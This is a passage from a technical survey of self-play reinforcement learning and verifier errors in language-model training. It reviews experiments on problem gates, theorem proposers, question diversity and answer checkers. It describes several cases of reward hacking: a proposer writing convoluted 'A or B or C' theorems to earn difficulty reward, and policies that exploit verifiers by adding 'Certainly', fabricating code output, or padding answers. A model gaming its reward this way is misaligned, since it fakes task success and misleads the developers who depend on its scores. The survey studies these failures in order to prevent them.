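Citations need the same caution, because a program can confirm that a cited page exists but not that it supports the claim. An answer could wrongly say that Lutyens designed the Hestercombe garden alone and cite the Wikipedia article on Hestercombe House, a real and relevant page that credits both him and Jekyll. A model can also overstate what it retrieves. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the proposer reasoned after a search that Alberta towns like Red Deer "could have been" centres of the fur trade, then recorded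 as a key fact that Red Deer was one.

Retrieved documents are least useful for checking an argument. If a question asks for the last castle built in England, a grader can compare the answer with "Castle Drogo", allowing for variations in wording. An essay on why nobody has built a castle there since could get every date, name and cost right and still give the wrong explanation. Checking the essay claim by claim would test the facts but not whether they justify the conclusion. Comparing its claims with those in a reference essay could also be unreliable, because two good essays might share few claims.

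## Choosing which self-made problems to train on

A question that asks only for a "Temptations singer" has several correct answers, so it harms training even if the judge compares every answer with the key correctly. Similarly, even if an interpreter runs every program correctly and a proof checker rejects every invalid proof, the training pool can fill with problems that have no stable answer, repeat one another, or are difficult in ways that teach the solver nothing. Most proposer rewards do little to prevent this because they depend mainly on how often the solver succeeds.

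### Varying the gate and the rewards separately

Pu and colleagues used their loop, in which a model predicts what Python programs will print, to find out which part of self-play keeps it stable. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, for up to 700 steps and varied three things:

- The data gate was either strict or off. With the gate off, every proposal that the system could parse entered the pool.
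- The solver's reward came either from the interpreter's output or from agreement among the rollouts.
- The proposer's reward was grounded if the interpreter's output decided which of the solver's answers passed, and intrinsic if the proposer's own prediction of the output did.

They then repeated the experiment in a small artificial language. The table gives the final accuracy on the trained task.

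| Data gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Strict | Grounded | Intrinsic | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Strict | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Intrinsic | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Intrinsic | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | 0.007 | 0.18 |
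| Untrained model | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

In Python, all three combinations with the gate learned the task, and all four without it ended far below the untrained model. The runs with the gate also improved at predicting inputs and writing code, which they were not trained on, while performance on both collapsed in the runs without it.

The failure of the fully grounded run is the surprising one, because its solver was trained on the interpreter's real output. It failed because of ambiguous programs, such as one that turns a set of three words into a list. Python can order the words differently each time it runs, but only one order is recorded as correct, so a solver that understands the program perfectly will still often fail. The proposer earns a high reward for these failures, so it writes more programs of this kind. Pu and colleagues found that the pool filled with programs whose output depended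 on such ordering, on how Python displays decimals, or on side effects. The strict gate would have rejected many of them.

The self-graded solvers failed in another way. Within about 200 steps, the gap between their agreement reward and their true accuracy reached roughly 1.0, the largest possible, which means the rollouts nearly always agreed and were nearly always wrong. Bad problems can do damage under an agreement reward because even a meaningless problem earns the maximum when every rollout gives the same answer.

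Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is sufficient for stability whatever the reward, but that is too strong as a general rule. Shafayat and colleagues and He and colleagues trained on competition problems that were written by people and had definite answers, and self-graded training still collapsed. A gate can establish that a problem has a right answer, but not that the most popular answer is right. The safer reading is that self-play on Python programs needs the gate, and that a self-graded solver may need more.

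### A language without ambiguous programs

The artificial language has 15 operators and two whole-number variables. An expression such as ADD(x, MUL(x, y)) always gives 8 when x is 2 and y is 3. The model had never seen the language before. The gate for this task rejects any expression that fails for at least one pair of values between −2 and 2, such as DIV(x, y), which fails when y is 0.

Without the gate, the solvers with a grounded reward finished at 0.50 and 0.58, close to the untrained model's 0.53. With 150 test problems, chance alone produces differences of about 0.04, so neither score shows a clear change. The self-graded solvers fell to 0.38 and 0.18. Ambiguity caused the grounded solvers' collapse, since they collapsed only where programs could be ambiguous. The self-graded solvers declined in both settings, so the cause was their reward.

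The filter therefore matters less than ensuring that every admitted problem has exactly one right answer. Some environments guarantee this by design. A Lean theorem that compiles has a definite meaning, though a proposer can still write a worthless one. Python programs and questions written from web pages come with no such guarantee.

### How much leakage a loop tolerates

Real filters make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues also tested an imperfect one. In the loop where both rewards were intrinsic, they let each invalid problem through with a fixed probability. When that probability was 5%, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely fell, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at 20%, but dropped to 0.004 at 40%.

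The collapse was not visible in a second test score, which averaged in easier problems and other kinds of task. At a 40% leak, this score was 0.329, slightly above the 0.313 at the start of that run. A developer who compared the two figures would have concluded that training was doing no harm. The developer could have seen the problem only by comparing the score with that of the strictly gated run, which reached 0.619, or by testing the trained task separately. The earliest warning was in the training data, where the gap widened long before any test score fell. Measuring that gap requires true answers for at least a sample of the problems, even if the reward doesn't use them.

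The leak rate is also easy to misread. It is the chance that an invalid problem gets into the pool, and the invalid share of the pool can be much larger. A 5% leak makes about 5% of the pool invalid if the proposer writes one invalid problem for every valid one, but 31% if it writes nine. Pu and colleagues argue that self-play adds to the damage, because the invalid problems that get in influence what the proposer writes next. They point out that the loop collapsed with the gate at 40%, even though that gate was still far better than chance by Youden's J, a standard measure of a checker's accuracy.

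Waiting until the model was stable before loosening the gate did not help either. One run used the strict gate for 150 steps and then allowed a 5% leak. It performed about as well as the strict run until step 400, but fell to 0.420 at step 450, against 0.674 for the strict run. Some of this drop may be chance, because a 5% leak from the very start had done almost no harm. Even so, a looser gate did not improve results in any of the experiments.

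### When a better-informed proposer makes things worse

Two of the ungated Python runs had a self-graded solver and differed only in the proposer's reward. The run whose proposer was checked against the interpreter collapsed sooner, a result Pu and colleagues call the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that a grounded proposer writes cleaner, better-structured programs and that rollouts agree more readily on these, so the solver settles more quickly into unanimous wrong answers.

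The reward formula suggests another explanation, which they did not test. A grounded proposer is rewarded most when the solver's answers are truly wrong, so it favours programs on which the popular answer is wrong. A self-graded solver then trains on those popular answers.

The evidence for the paradox is limited. It concerns only the speed of collapse, since both runs ended near zero. In the artificial language, the run with the ungrounded proposer finished lower, at 0.18 against 0.38 for the run with the grounded one. With the gate on, the same pairing of grounded proposer and self-graded solver reached 0.67 in Python. The practical lesson is only that grounding one role does not necessarily make the whole loop safer.

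### Theorems that are hard for the wrong reason

A gate can remove broken problems, but a valid problem may still be useless. Bailey and colleagues observed this in long runs of self-play with Lean theorems. Their proposer receives a target theorem that the solver has not yet proved and writes a simpler one that might help. The solver attempts the simpler theorem eight times. The proposer's reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed. The reward is zero if every attempt fails or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in its batch.

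When this was the whole reward, the proposer learned to write convoluted theorems, many of which claimed that at least one of several loosely related statements was true. Such a theorem can be hard to prove simply because the solver has to find a statement that holds, even if the proof needs no new mathematics. Late in the run, over 80% of the proposed theorems had conclusions of this "A or B or C" form, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion was nearly ten times as long as a target's. This proposer produced more theorems of suitable difficulty than the version Bailey and colleagues recommend, yet the solver proved fewer targets. This is reward hacking, because the proposer met the difficulty measure without producing useful theorems.

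Their remedy is a guide, a third copy of the model that scores each theorem and stays fixed during training. It rates relevance to the target from 0 to 5, complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy as 1 if the theorem has unnecessary conditions and 0 if not. The proposer's reward, before scaling, becomes

$$R=(1-s)\times\max\left(0,\ \text{relevance}+(2-\text{complexity})+(1-\text{redundancy})\right)$$

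with a reward of 0 whenever complexity is 3 or 4. Suppose the solver proves a theorem in 2 of 8 attempts, and the guide gives it 4 for relevance and 0 for both complexity and redundancy. The reward is 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. If the proposer added a few unrelated alternatives to the conclusion, complexity would rise to at least 3 and the reward would fall to 0.

Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to the number of targets solved and projected where each method would level off. The full method's projected ceiling was 7% higher than that of plain reinforcement learning on the targets. The guide accounts for only a small part of this gain. Without it, the projected ceiling fell from 67.1% to 65.5%, and the projections vary by about 1.1 points. Most of the benefit seems to come from showing the proposer an unsolved target. When they removed both the target and the guide, self-play did no better than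 plain reinforcement learning, even though the solver had plenty of difficult theorems to practise on.

The guide may matter more in longer runs than these figures show. The surge in convoluted theorems began only after about 4 million proof attempts, so a shorter experiment would have missed it. Keeping the proposer fixed is a simpler way to prevent this drift. That also beat plain reinforcement learning, but it did worse than training the proposer without a guide, because the solver soon mastered everything the fixed proposer wrote.

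The guide's success also depended on human work. Bailey and colleagues read the theorems from a long trial run, noted the flaws and rewrote the guide's instructions to give theorems with those flaws lower scores. The penalty for complexity therefore targets an exploit they had already seen, and a proposer might find another that the guide doesn't detect. They expect the hardest problems to require a guide that learns during training.

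The solver's training method can also undermine the proposer. With one popular algorithm, the solver became almost deterministic, so it proved most theorems either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning.

### The same question in new words

Repetition is harder to detect than complexity. If 10 chickens and rabbits have 28 legs, there are 6 chickens and 4 rabbits. The same calculation shows that 10 motorcycles and cars with 28 wheels must be 6 motorcycles and 4 cars. The two questions share few words, but a solver that can answer one learns almost nothing from the other. *R-Diverse* (Li, He et al., 2026) calls this the diversity illusion.

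R-Zero penalizes questions that share wording with others in the same batch but keeps no record of earlier batches. The share of its questions that GPT-4o classified as repeating an earlier one rose from 71% to 84% over five rounds. The trained model's average score on mathematics benchmarks peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth, almost back to the untrained model's 42.6.

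R-Zero's proposer can also satisfy a word-based measure of diversity without writing more varied questions. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, measured how many distinct word pairs the proposer's questions contained. The score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps, then recovered only because the questions had become much longer, and longer questions contain more distinct pairs. The extra length also made the questions harder to answer, but not because they required deeper reasoning.

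R-Diverse compares solution methods instead of wording. A coding model turns each question into a short Python program that would solve it, and the proposer loses reward if the program resembles those from the same round or any earlier one. The chicken and car questions would give nearly the same program. The method works only for questions that a short program can represent. With this change, the share of repeats fell only from 59% to 53%, but the mathematics average rose in every round, reaching 52.6. R-Diverse labels its questions by majority vote, as R-Zero does, so wrong votes are unlikely to be the whole reason for R-Zero's decline.

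*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) presents Prism, a system that measures variety by topic. Before training, Prism sorts about 12,500 human-written problems into 128 clusters of similar meaning. The untrained model's questions fell into 89 of these clusters. After the model was trained with R-Zero, its questions fell into only 65, and one cluster held 951 questions, nearly all about finding the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another.

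Prism multiplies the usual difficulty reward by a bonus for neglected clusters:

$$\text{reward}=\text{difficulty score}\times\left(1+5\,e^{-n_c/\bar n}\right)$$

Here n_c is a running count of questions in the cluster and n̄ is the average count across clusters. The difficulty score peaks at 1 when 75% of the solver's answers agree and is 0 if fewer than 50% or more than 90% do. At the peak, the reward is 6 for a question in an empty cluster, 2.84 in an average cluster, and about 1 in a heavily overused cluster. Because the bonus multiplies the difficulty score, a question that is far too hard or too easy gets no reward, however unusual its topic.

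Prism's questions covered 107 clusters, and the extra computation added only 1.7% to training time. Prism's effect on ability is much less certain. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 79.60% under R-Zero to 81.02%, a difference of seven problems. Mishra tried four strengths for the bonus and reported the best. Two of the other three scored below R-Zero, so the gain depends on a setting developers would have to tune. The coverage figures also use the same clusters as the reward, so they are a weak test of whether the questions became more varied in any other sense.

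### Steering with outside examples

A developer can show the proposer examples of good problems instead of penalizing repetition. R-Few, the method of Yu and colleagues, includes up to five human-written examples in each prompt to the proposer. It draws them from a random 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions from the web. The solver also trains on these examples, along with self-made questions of medium difficulty. The table shows averages over nine benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning.

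| Method | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of the human data | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the human data | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE, with web documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| Training on all the human data | 54.3 | 56.0 |

For the larger model, 5% of the human data did as well as all of it. For the smaller one, a clear gap remained, and SPICE did slightly better without any human-written questions. Although the method is called R-Few, 5% of the collection is about 11,600 questions. The solver practised on them directly, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from better proposals. Including a model trained only on those questions would have helped. R-Few kept the length and variety of its questions steady, while R-Zero's drifted. Choosing examples from one subject also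 tended to improve that subject most, which gives developers some control over what the model learns.

*CompassPlay* uses outside examples to estimate how useful a problem would be for training the solver. For any problem with a known solution, a developer can compute the solver's gradient, the direction in which to change its parameters to make that solution more likely. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the gradient for its new problem and the average gradient for a set of reference problems. The reward is near 1 if training on the new problem would move the solver's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the reference problems, and near 0 if the two directions are unrelated. The proposer can therefore receive very different rewards for two problems with the same solve rate.

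With 32 solved mathematics problems as the reference, this reward raised AZR's coding average from 56.9 to 58.4 and its mathematics average from 47.7 to 50.4, although the solver still practised only on code. The mathematics gain is uncertain because the 2.7-point increase is smaller than the standard deviation across three runs, which was 2.9 points. The method also took 95 GPU-hours, compared with 71 for AZR. When both had used about 69, the method led by 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics. The reward can also be exploited, as the copied theorems in the Lean experiment showed. Keeping the reference problems out of the proposer's prompt removes the easiest way to copy them.

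These remedies address different faults, and some help much more than others. In Python, the model learned with the gate and was ruined without it, and the gate requires only an extra run of each program. The other remedies typically added one to four points, which was sometimes within the range of chance. A developer should therefore get the gate right first, then read samples of the proposals throughout training to see which other faults appear. If the problems are convoluted, the developer should add a guide, and if they are repetitive, a memory of past questions. If the problems are varied and clear but the target scores don't improve, the best-supported remedy, at least in theorem proving, is to show the proposer unsolved targets.

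### Running out of things to learn

Most of these remedies bring in something from outside the loop, such as target theorems, human questions or solved examples. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) offer a reason for this in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. They argue that self-play keeps improving a model only while each round adds information the model can learn, and that rewards alone cannot ensure this.

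A closed loop can teach a model something because a learner with limited computing power can't work out all the consequences of the information it has. The results of a computation can therefore be new to the learner, even though computation adds no information in the classical theory. The rules of chess, for example, already determine the best move in every position, but a player with limited computing power can't work out all those moves. Predicting a program's output is also harder than running the program, so even a modest proposer with an interpreter can set problems that teach the solver something.

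Liu and colleagues measure learnable information with a recent quantity, epiplexity. They estimate it by adding up the model's prediction error on each piece of data when the model first sees it, then subtracting the error on the same data after training. If the average error on a 1,000-token text falls from 2.0 bits per token to 1.2, the estimate is 800 bits. A text that the model could already predict gives almost nothing. Random digits also give almost nothing unless the model memorises them, because training can't make new ones easier to predict. This matches the usual practice of choosing problems that are neither too easy nor too hard, but it also accounts for structure, which a solve rate misses. For example, predicting the output of a program that prints a coin toss has a solve rate of 50%, but the model learns nothing from it.

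In small experiments with AZR's three types of problem, induction contained the most learnable information, which is consistent with AZR's lower score without induction problems. Over repeated rounds of self-play, the amount of learnable information fluctuated instead of growing. Liu and colleagues recommend passing the solver's improvements on to the proposer and verifier, increasing the model's size or thinking time as the problems become richer, and having the loop seek out new material that suits its current weaknesses.

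This evidence does not fully support the word "only" in Liu and colleagues' title. They require learnable information to increase from round to round, but a loop could presumably keep improving on a steady supply of new material. The experiments also don't show that rounds with more learnable information produce better solvers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet widely validated the measure, and that some learnable structure may be useless for the intended task. Convoluted theorems, for example, may well contain plenty of such structure.

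Still, the healthiest run in Pu and colleagues' study ran short of new problems. With the strict gate, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer supplied new problems, then more slowly until about step 440 as it reused stored ones, and then it stopped improving. By the late stage, less than 1% of the 128 proposals produced at each step were entering the pool, or about one new problem per step. Loosening the gate did not increase the usable share until training had collapsed. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage to proposals that no longer matched the solver's level, and they recommend a better curriculum or regular additions of outside problems.

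## Measuring the verifier's errors before training

A policy will learn the wrong things if the verifier misgrades its answers, even when the training problems are varied and well posed. A developer can estimate how often this happens by collecting responses, establishing which are right, and checking how the verifier grades them. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of right responses that it rejects. These rates predict the effect of random errors fairly well, but they are a poor guide to errors that the policy can learn to produce at will.

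### From error rates to a weaker signal

Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of right ones. Suppose also that the errors are random, meaning that they depend on nothing about a response except whether it is right. A right response then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1. Under a perfect verifier the averages would be 1 and 0, so the gap between right and wrong has shrunk from 1 to 0.7. With a false-positive rate a and a false-negative rate b, the gap is

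$$J=(1-b)-a=1-a-b$$

Youden's J is the rate at which the verifier accepts right responses minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Only this difference matters in GRPO, because the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward. If the verifier accepts 80% of right responses and 10% of wrong ones, and half the rollouts in a group are right, the mean reward is 0.45 on average. Right responses then average 0.35 above the mean and wrong ones 0.35 below. With a perfect verifier, both distances would be 0.5.

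GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the result on problems that the policy usually fails or usually solves. If the policy solves a problem half the time, the signal shrinks to about 70% of the size it would have with an error-free verifier. If the policy solves the problem one time in eight, false positives also increase the standard deviation, and the signal shrinks to about 59%.

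Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this means for a whole training run. When J is above 0, the policy moves towards right answers, more slowly the smaller J is. At 0, right and wrong responses earn the same on average, so the reward gives no direction. Below 0, wrong responses earn more and training makes the policy worse. To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems and reversed verdicts at random, at set rates:

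| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The untrained model solved 12.8% of problems, so training with J = 0 barely changed its accuracy, and training with a slightly negative J severely reduced it. The two rows at J = 0.3 differ because false positives do more harm than false negatives here. A likely reason is the division by the standard deviation. This model failed most problems, so a verifier that accepted 70% of wrong answers passed many of them in each group, which increased the standard deviation.

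According to the theory, noise slows learning without changing the final accuracy, and a verifier with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one. The runs stopped after 1,410 steps, too early to test whether the final accuracy is the same. The theory also assumes no KL penalty. With a penalty, the same equations give a final accuracy that depends on J, and longer training cannot remove the difference between a noisy verifier and a perfect one.

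### What answer checkers get wrong

Programs that compare a final answer with a key seldom accept a wrong answer, but they reject many right ones. Gupta and Joshi report results from the study *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), which found a precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) of at least 0.99 on mathematics. Recall (the share of right answers that are accepted) averaged only 0.86 to 0.93, and it fell to 0.35 to 0.58 on general science questions. Recall was also lower for stronger models, because they solve complex problems whose answers the programs fail to match.

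The share of a checker's rejections that are mistaken can be much higher than its false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers it rejects. *TinyV* (2025) audited 226,000 rejected answers and found that 38.5% were correct. Most of these had been rejected because they differed from the answer key in language, formatting or notation. The 38.5% is a share of rejections, not of all correct answers. For example, if a policy gets 850 of 1,000 problems right and the checker has a recall of 0.9, the checker wrongly rejects 85 answers and correctly rejects 150. About 36% of its rejections are mistaken, although its false-negative rate is 10%.

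Finding false negatives doesn't always require human labels. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, started from known answers and rewrote them in ways that could not change their meaning, for instance by adding a full stop. Any rejection of such a rewrite is certainly an error. The audit covered 4,990 answers and four widely used checker configurations:

| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Rewrites that received a verdict |
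|---|---|---|
| String clean-up from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 100% |
| String, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | 100% |

The last two rows show the same library in two settings, which disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in the default setting. The three-stage checker never rejected a right answer, but it gave no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites. A training loop that scores a missing verdict as 0 would turn each of those into a false negative.

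Xin also created wrong answers by changing numbers by 1. Three configurations rejected them all. The three-stage checker accepted every one once the true answer reached 10,000, because it tolerates a relative error of 0.01%. Its false-positive rate was 0% below that threshold and 100% above it, for an average of 16.0% on this test. These figures show which faults to repair first, but they are not error rates for a real training run, because a policy does not produce such variants in the same proportions.

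Wrong answer keys can also be common, and no checker can make up for them. Gupta and Joshi cite a check that found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of problems asking for a database query.

### How much random noise training tolerates

Some models learn well from very noisy rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, so J was only 0.2. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without noise.

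Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similar tolerance of verifier errors in programming. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP exercises and reversed every test result for randomly chosen groups of rollouts. At noise rates from 5% to 20%, the average score late in training stayed within 1 point of the clean run's 0.890. At 30% it was about 2 points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially. The test set had only 90 problems, so the uncertainty is larger than the effect. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

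Reversing a whole group is a mild form of noise. Every advantage in the group changes sign but keeps its size, so if this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the clean one. At 10% noise, the average keeps its sign and 80% of its clean size. Errors in single rollouts at the same rate have the same J of 0.8, but they distort the comparisons within the group. In the runs at 10% noise, the best score was 0.891 with whole groups reversed and 0.864 with single rollouts reversed, against 0.900 without noise. The single-rollout figure comes from only two runs.

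Tolerance of reward errors also varies between models and training set-ups. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were wrong on 30% of questions, even though J was 0.4, which predicts only slower learning. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues trained with a KL penalty and without GRPO's clipping rule, and random errors lowered their models' scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) links tolerance to how well a model already handles the task. Qwen2.5-7B did reasonably well on mathematics even with random rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B gained nothing meaningful from them. The 72.02% is therefore weaker evidence that training tolerates noisy verifiers than it looks, because a Qwen model may need little information from the reward to do well on MATH-500.

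### Errors the policy can learn to produce

Unlike random errors, a verifier's systematic errors depend on some feature of the response, such as its format or wording, so a policy can learn to cause or avoid them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the right answer to these sums, so they could add any error to the verifier and still measure true accuracy.

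| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
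| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The last three errors are exploitable false positives. The models exploited the "Certainly" error by putting the word in front of mostly sound reasoning. Once nearly every response contained it, all rollouts earned the same reward and learning stopped. They exploited the "python" error by writing code they could not run and making up its output, so training reinforced a habit that produces wrong answers. J does not reflect this risk because few responses contain the trigger at the start of training, so the measured false-positive rate is very low.

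The trigger's frequency in the untrained policy's responses and its conditional advantage are more informative. The conditional advantage is the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to the responses containing the trigger. Suppose four rollouts in a group of eight are right, with an advantage of +1 each, and four are wrong, with −1 each. If three rollouts contain the trigger and one of those is right, the conditional advantage is (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or about −0.33.

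Egashira and colleagues tested this on 51 three-word phrases, rewarding each in a separate training run. Rewarding "reason step by", which appeared in 12.8% of responses and had a conditional advantage of −0.13, drove true accuracy down to 2%. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of responses. The policy stopped using it, and accuracy reached 89%. "To the result" was common and usually accompanied right answers, and accuracy in its run levelled off at 68%.

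A verifier with fewer errors can do more harm. When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the initial false-positive rate fell, but the models ended up worse, probably because they learned to overestimate or underestimate. The effect of an error also depends on the policy. An instruction-tuned model never wrote "python" during training, so the verifier error involving that word did not affect it.

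False negatives were less harmful in these experiments because the models could often learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and then improved at the arithmetic. The experiments used only artificial errors on one simple task, though a 32-billion-parameter model showed the same overall pattern.

### Good enough or destructive

The tolerance that Plesner and colleagues found seems to contradict Zhu and Kang's conclusion that noisy data is destructive to RLVR. Gupta and Joshi attribute the difference to the kind of error. Zhu and Kang replaced correct answer keys with wrong answers that the model tended to give. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

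Such errors are systematic, but the policy can't learn a general exploit from them. A wrong key rewards the same mistake every time the problem comes up, so the errors don't average out as random ones do. But learning that mistake earns no reward on other problems, so accuracy erodes instead of collapsing. The errors from the leaky MBPP tests described earlier were also systematic but not exploitable, and they barely changed held-out accuracy. But *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found that nearly half of the wrongly granted reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that a developer could have identified in advance.

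Zhu and Kang's result also shows a limit of J. If every key is wrong, right answers earn 0 and some wrong ones earn 1, so J is below 0 and the theory for random errors predicts collapse, but the actual loss was much smaller. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) corrupted keys in a similar way and found that Qwen models still improved on new problems with almost every key wrong, while Llama models tended to earn high rewards but generalise poorly. An imperfect verifier can therefore be good enough when its errors are random and the model already has some skill at the task, though neither condition protects a run from an error that the policy can exploit.

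### Correcting for known error rates

If the errors are random and a developer knows both rates, a simple formula removes their average effect. It replaces each reward r with

$$\hat r=\frac{r-a}{J}$$

For the verifier with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, an accepted response now counts as 1.29 and a rejected one as −0.14. Correct responses again average 1 and incorrect ones 0. At J = 0.1, the formula multiplies every reward by ten, which also magnifies chance errors. Developers have to apply the correction after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it.

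Gupta and Joshi report that Cai, Wang and colleagues developed a second correction that needs only the false-negative rate. A small model estimates the rate during training by rechecking about 10% of the answers that the rules reject. When Cai's team added false negatives tied to answer format, the correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, corrections gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. They failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys even when given the true error rates, and no one has tested them against exploitable false positives.

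Correcting the verifier's verdicts may be simpler. TinyV uses a small model to recheck every answer that the rules reject. This added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each step take 6% longer. The recheck may introduce its own false positives, and the survey found no reported rate for them.

### An audit against an exact oracle

False-positive and false-negative rates suit a verifier that only passes or fails a response. For rewards that give partial credit, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) measures selection error, the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two responses, with a tie counting as half. For a pass-or-fail verifier with random errors, selection error equals (1 − J)/2, so a J of 0.7 gives a selection error of 0.15, and a verifier that guesses by coin toss has a selection error of 0.5.

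The test task is to explain access decisions. A set of rules allows or blocks each request based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role, and the model must name the features that decide the outcome. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out the deciding features exactly. This program serves as the oracle, a verifier that is never wrong. The model's true score combines the precision and recall of its list.

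The researchers then built seven kinds of faulty verifier. Before training, they audited most of them on artificial explanations of known quality, including accurate, incomplete and padded ones. One verifier checked only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision. If three features settle a case, a list of eight that includes those three also passes, so this verifier could not detect padding, and its selection error was 0.208. Another checked only whether the response stated the right decision, so it could not tell good explanations from bad ones, and its selection error was 0.504.

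Next, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each verifier while the oracle scored every rollout. The model started at 0.731 on held-out cases, and training on the exact reward raised it to an average of 0.871. The faulty verifiers led to four outcomes, shown here with one run of each:

| Outcome | What the verifier did | Selection error | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
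| Hacked | Checked only that the named features were enough | 0.208 | 0.667 |
| Starved | Checked only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Diluted | Misread each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678 |
| Harmless | Confused closely related features | 0.030 | 0.844 |

In the hacked run, the model padded its lists, and the verifier's score was 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In the starved run, nearly every rollout stated the right decision and earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. The diluted run did almost as badly as the hacked one. Its 15% error rate is similar to the noise that Plesner and colleagues found tolerable, but it applies to each of ten features, so it corrupts about 80% of rollouts.

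Selection error alone does not distinguish these outcomes. The decision-only verifier had by far the highest selection error but did less damage than two others because it rarely changed the model. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore add a short pilot run to measure how often all rollouts in a group earn the same reward. They also record whether a verifier is optimistic, meaning it scores responses above their true quality on average. For the same selection error and share of useful steps, optimistic verifiers did about 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones.

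The researchers fitted that relation after the original runs, so the better test is their replication with different software, models and settings. The four outcomes recurred. The verifier that missed padding did damage in all ten replication runs, and in seven the damage exceeded two standard errors. But the damage relative to training on the exact reward was smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with 0.218 in the original runs. The team tested several explanations, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, and none accounted for the difference. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage, by a ratio of 3.2, but the interval around that ratio runs from 1.0 to 10.5. A developer can therefore use the audit to anticipate the kind of failure, but not its severity. All the evidence comes from small models and one narrow type of task.

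### A procedure for auditing a verifier

These results suggest the following procedure:

1. Record the verifier's exact version and settings. Run it on harmless rewrites of the answer key and on answers with deliberate mistakes, and count missing verdicts separately from rejections.
2. Sample rollouts from the policy itself, on problems of every difficulty. Label some accepted and some rejected responses using people or an independent check. The training logs are no substitute, since Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that they cannot reveal whether accepted responses are wrong.
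3. Convert the labels into error rates. Suppose the verifier accepts 450 of 1,000 rollouts, and labels for 100 accepted and 100 rejected ones reveal 11 wrong acceptances and 18 wrong rejections. Scaled up, that is about 50 false positives among 500 wrong responses and 99 false negatives among 500 right ones, or rates of 10% and 20%.
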